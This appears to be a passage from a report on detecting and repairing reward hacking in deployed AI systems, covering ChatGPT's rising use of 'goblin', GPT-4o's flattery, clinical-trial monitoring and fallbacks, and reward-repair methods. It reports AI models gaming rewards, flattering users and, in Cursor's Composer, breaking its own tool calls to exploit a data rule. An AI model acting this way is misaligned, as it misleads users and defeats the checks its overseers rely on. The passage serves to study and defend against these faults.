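The new process did not catch ChatGPT's growing use of the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few replies asked colleagues to include the word in their investigation. They did not find the rise especially alarming. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, staff noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

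Staff then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI removed that reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and also tended to use creature words, so engineers added an instruction against it.

This audit traced a behaviour to a faulty reward, which few explanation tools have done for a deployed product. However, it began only after people had noticed the behaviour, and the reward came from OpenAI's own personality training, not from live feedback. The investigators could also easily count mentions of goblins, while a subtler habit would have given them less to search for.

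### Why a release test must be independent of the reward

Suppose an operator releases a new policy only if it earns at least as much proxy reward as the old one. In the earlier example with behaviours A, B and C, the policy that always chooses C passes with a proxy reward of 3 against 1.5, although its true value is −5. An exploit raises the proxy reward, so it passes a test based on that reward, and a more effective exploit passes by a wider margin.

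Testing on new users does not solve this, because the test can still rely on the same kind of feedback as training. GPT-4o's training and A/B test both used thumbs ratings. Han and colleagues propose combining their release test based on predicted hearts with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because the heart model mainly captures a positive tone.

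A measure left out of the reward formula can still improve when a model exploits the reward. Return visits to ChatGPT were measured separately from thumbs ratings, but flattery apparently raised both. A useful measure has to stay flat or get worse when the exploit appears, as Composer's editing rate did. For a booking agent, that means checking whether the booking is in the database rather than whether the customer thanked the agent.

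Engineers also have to keep the measure out of training, and they should not use it repeatedly to pick the best of many candidates, because that selection also optimises for the measure. In September 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. A test built after training cannot have shaped the model directly, although it may still miss the same problems as the tests that did.

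Frequent updates can also let small losses in quality add up unnoticed. Cursor checks that each new version of Composer is not significantly worse than the last. If its tests can only detect drops of at least one percentage point, they will miss an update that lowers quality by 0.1 points. A week of five-hour cycles, or about 34 such updates, would lower quality by 3.4 points even though every version passed. An operator can catch this by also comparing each version with a fixed baseline from a month ago.

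### Watching a learner during a clinical trial

Health researchers have published the most detailed procedures for supervising a system that learns while in use. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements: the algorithm must not harm participants, and it must leave data that researchers can analyse afterwards. Its example is Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, where the likely harm is mild. The app could send so many messages that people get annoyed and drop out, or so few that they miss out on the treatment.

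They sort possible faults by urgency. A red fault harms participants or ruins the data, for example when someone receives an unreasonable number of messages. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or personalising, and a green one only needs documenting. Red and yellow faults trigger an automatic email to the engineers.

For many faults, the team also prepares a *fallback*, a procedure that takes over without waiting for a person. Oralytics had three:

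1. Each morning, the system drew up a schedule of messages for the next 70 days. If the phone lost contact with the server, the app followed the last schedule it had saved.
2. If the system could not draw up a schedule, it chose whether to send each message with a probability of 50%.
3. If data arrived late or damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

All three came into use. According to Trella and colleagues, when the learning service went down on 16 November 2023, the saved schedules covered the 23 participants affected. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) describes a second trial, MiWaves, which aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 young adults. If an update failed there, the algorithm kept using its last policy. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants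 without passing the change to the algorithm, which then assigned one person's treatment to another. Engineers fixed this within a day.

These incidents were crashes, lost connections and mismatched records, which leave clear technical traces, and none was reward hacking. A policy that exploits its reward sends valid messages at valid times, so it would set off few of these alarms. For another health app, *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) separates monitoring for failed updates from statistical monitoring, which compares how often people received notifications with the probabilities the algorithm had learned. Even statistical monitoring checks only whether the system carries out its policy, not whether the policy benefits people.

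In Oralytics, staff checked the number of messages every day, and the trial was judged on brushing quality. Both practices would help against a faulty reward because neither depends on the reward. The team also kept the raw sensor data needed to calculate brushing quality.

The third fallback, ignoring damaged data, is sensible when the learner cannot easily cause the damage. A toothbrushing app can do so only indirectly, perhaps by annoying people until they stop using it. The same fallback would be dangerous in some other systems. Cursor had a similar rule, and Composer exploited it by breaking its own tool calls.

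Later work keeps the same approach. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that without dedicated monitoring, failures can spread quickly and silently. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a plan for the forthcoming ADAPT trial on physical activity to keep the last validated component whenever a weekly update fails its checks. This protects against a bad update, but not against a fault already in the validated version. OpenAI had that problem when it went back to the March version of GPT-4o, which was also too flattering.

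### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Once an operator knows that a reward is faulty, someone has to correct it, usually by hand. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this with Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which keeps the original proxy reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\text{repaired reward} = \text{proxy reward} + g.$$

The method repeats five steps.

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is the unrepaired proxy.
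2. Record how this policy behaves, along with a *reference policy*, such as the previous system or a simple set of rules.
3. Show people pairs of recordings, one from each policy, and ask which they prefer.
4. Fit $g$, a small neural network, so that the repaired reward agrees with their answers.
5. Return to the first step with the repaired reward.

The fourth step minimises the sum of three terms. The first is the usual penalty for disagreeing with people's preferences. The second discourages correcting the rewards for pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The third discourages correcting the reward for the preferred recording in pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. The method therefore tends to lower the reward for bad behaviour instead of raising it for good behaviour.

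The example with A, B and C shows why this helps. The proxy scores them 1, 2 and 3, but their true values are 1, 2 and −5. The policy trained on the proxy chooses C, the reference policy chooses A, and people prefer A. Raising A's score to 3.5 would match that preference, but the learner would then settle on A even though B is better. Lowering C's score to 0 also matches the preference, and it leaves B with the highest score. This works because the proxy overrated only C and scored A and B correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think reward hacking usually follows this pattern, but they weaken the second and third terms over time in case it doesn't.

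They tested PBRR in four simulated environments that Pan and colleagues or Laidlaw and colleagues had also used: pandemic policy, insulin dosing, highway traffic and tomato watering. After two corrections, PBRR's policies did substantially better than every other method's in three environments, and about as well as the best other method's in traffic. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch and Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty for moving away from the reference policy. By the end, PBRR had matched or outperformed every other method in all four environments and had outperformed the reference policy. It still did well when the reference policy was random. In insulin dosing, however, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made the results worse again.

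Each result is an average of only three runs, and a program, not people, generated the preferences from the true reward with some random error. A human rater would have to compare two complete insulin histories of 5,760 steps each. In the tomato task, a rater who could not see that the tomatoes were dry would prefer the wrong recording. PBRR also finds a fault by training a policy that exploits it. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a live system users would experience each exploit before anyone corrected it, unless the operator ran the first two steps offline.

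### Telling people what to correct

People may give better corrections if they know where the reward is uncertain. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this with a robot arm that learns a reward from demonstrations. A person guides the arm by hand as it carries a mug across a table, and the program infers how much each feature matters, such as keeping the mug upright or staying away from a laptop.

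When a person demonstrates how a robot arm should carry a mug near a laptop, the arm's distance from the laptop may vary widely between demonstrations. The person may not care about that distance, or may have been busy keeping the mug level. Merker and colleagues give each feature, such as this distance, a weight $\theta$ for how much it matters to the person and an attention level $\beta$. The demonstrations depend on these two values only through their product $\beta\theta$, so when attention is close to zero, they contain almost no information about the weight. Their program picks out features whose variation may reflect inattention and prompts the person for new demonstrations that pay attention to them.

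Twelve people each tried three versions of a robot's request for more demonstrations. In one, the robot gave no guidance; in another, it first attempted the task to show what it had learned so far; and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's attempt. People who watched the attempt often misidentified the problem.

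Most of the gain depended on how the program used the answers. After naming a feature, it could weight people's demonstrations on the assumption that they had attended to that feature. Without this weighting, naming the feature did not help (−0.017). When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three versions, the versions no longer differed significantly. Naming the feature did not reduce people's workload either. Only five of the 12 people preferred it, and another five preferred watching the robot.

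Unlike the studies of XRL-DINE and similar tools, this study measured whether an explanation led to a better reward. But the message always named the right feature, and the researchers had told participants all four goals beforehand. An operator whose reward omits a goal may not have a complete list of goals.

### A weight or a limit

The simplest repair is to change a weight in the reward. Meta's researchers judged the lighter weight on hearts a good balance, despite the extra goodbyes. For later work, Han and colleagues suggest a constraint under which the model is trained for hearts only among replies that score high enough on helpfulness.

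A weight sets a price. Suppose that one formula scores each reply at 0.7 times its helpfulness plus $w$ times its heart score, and that a needless goodbye lowers helpfulness by 1 point and raises the heart score by 3. The goodbye pays off when

$$3w > 0.7,$$

so the learner avoids it at $w = 0.1$ and adopts it at $w = 0.3$. A goodbye that earned 10 points for hearts would pay off at both weights. With a minimum helpfulness score, the needless goodbye is out of bounds however many hearts it earns, while a goodbye to someone who is leaving remains acceptable.

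Meta's actual training gave even less protection than this formula. It used separate sets of prompts for each goal, so the helpfulness model apparently never scored the replies that were rewarded for attracting hearts. The proposed constraint would apply both models to the same reply.

Constraints also have drawbacks. The learner gets no reward for exceeding the minimum helpfulness, so helpfulness may fall to that level, whereas a weighted helpfulness term keeps rewarding improvement. The learner can also meet the minimum with replies that the helpfulness model overrates. The minimum has to apply to each reply, because a minimum average would let good replies offset needless goodbyes.

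Han and colleagues did not test their proposal. The nearest published result is from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to be as helpful as possible within the limits of its safety policy. OpenAI reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness over models trained to refuse, but it did not compare the method with a weighted sum. Oralytics used both a weight, in its cost term, and a limit, in its bounds on the probability of sending a message.

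### What the safeguards cost in speed

Some of these measures hardly slow a learner down. Counting words in sample replies, tracking an editing rate and keeping an old version ready can fit into a five-hour cycle, and a constraint adds no delay once someone has chosen the threshold. In the robot study, three targeted demonstrations took less than a minute in total. The fallbacks in the clinical trials took engineers time beforehand, but a missed update had little effect on algorithms that updated daily or weekly.

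Checks that need people or live traffic are slower. GPT-4o's flattery became clear to OpenAI two days after the full release, even with hundreds of millions of users. If Cursor held back every version of Composer for a two-day trial, it could release about three updates a week instead of 34. It could keep training during the trial, but on feedback from an outdated version. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such data makes over-optimisation more likely, so a slow release test could contribute to the problem it is meant to catch.

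An operator can avoid part of this trade-off by running the slow checks alongside the fast cycle, for example by having experts review one version a week. The learner still updates as quickly, but if a fault appears just after a review, 34 versions may reach users before the next review. That risk may be acceptable for a code editor, where a programmer can reject a bad edit, but it is much harder to justify for a chatbot that people ask about their health, or for any system whose users cannot see the result.
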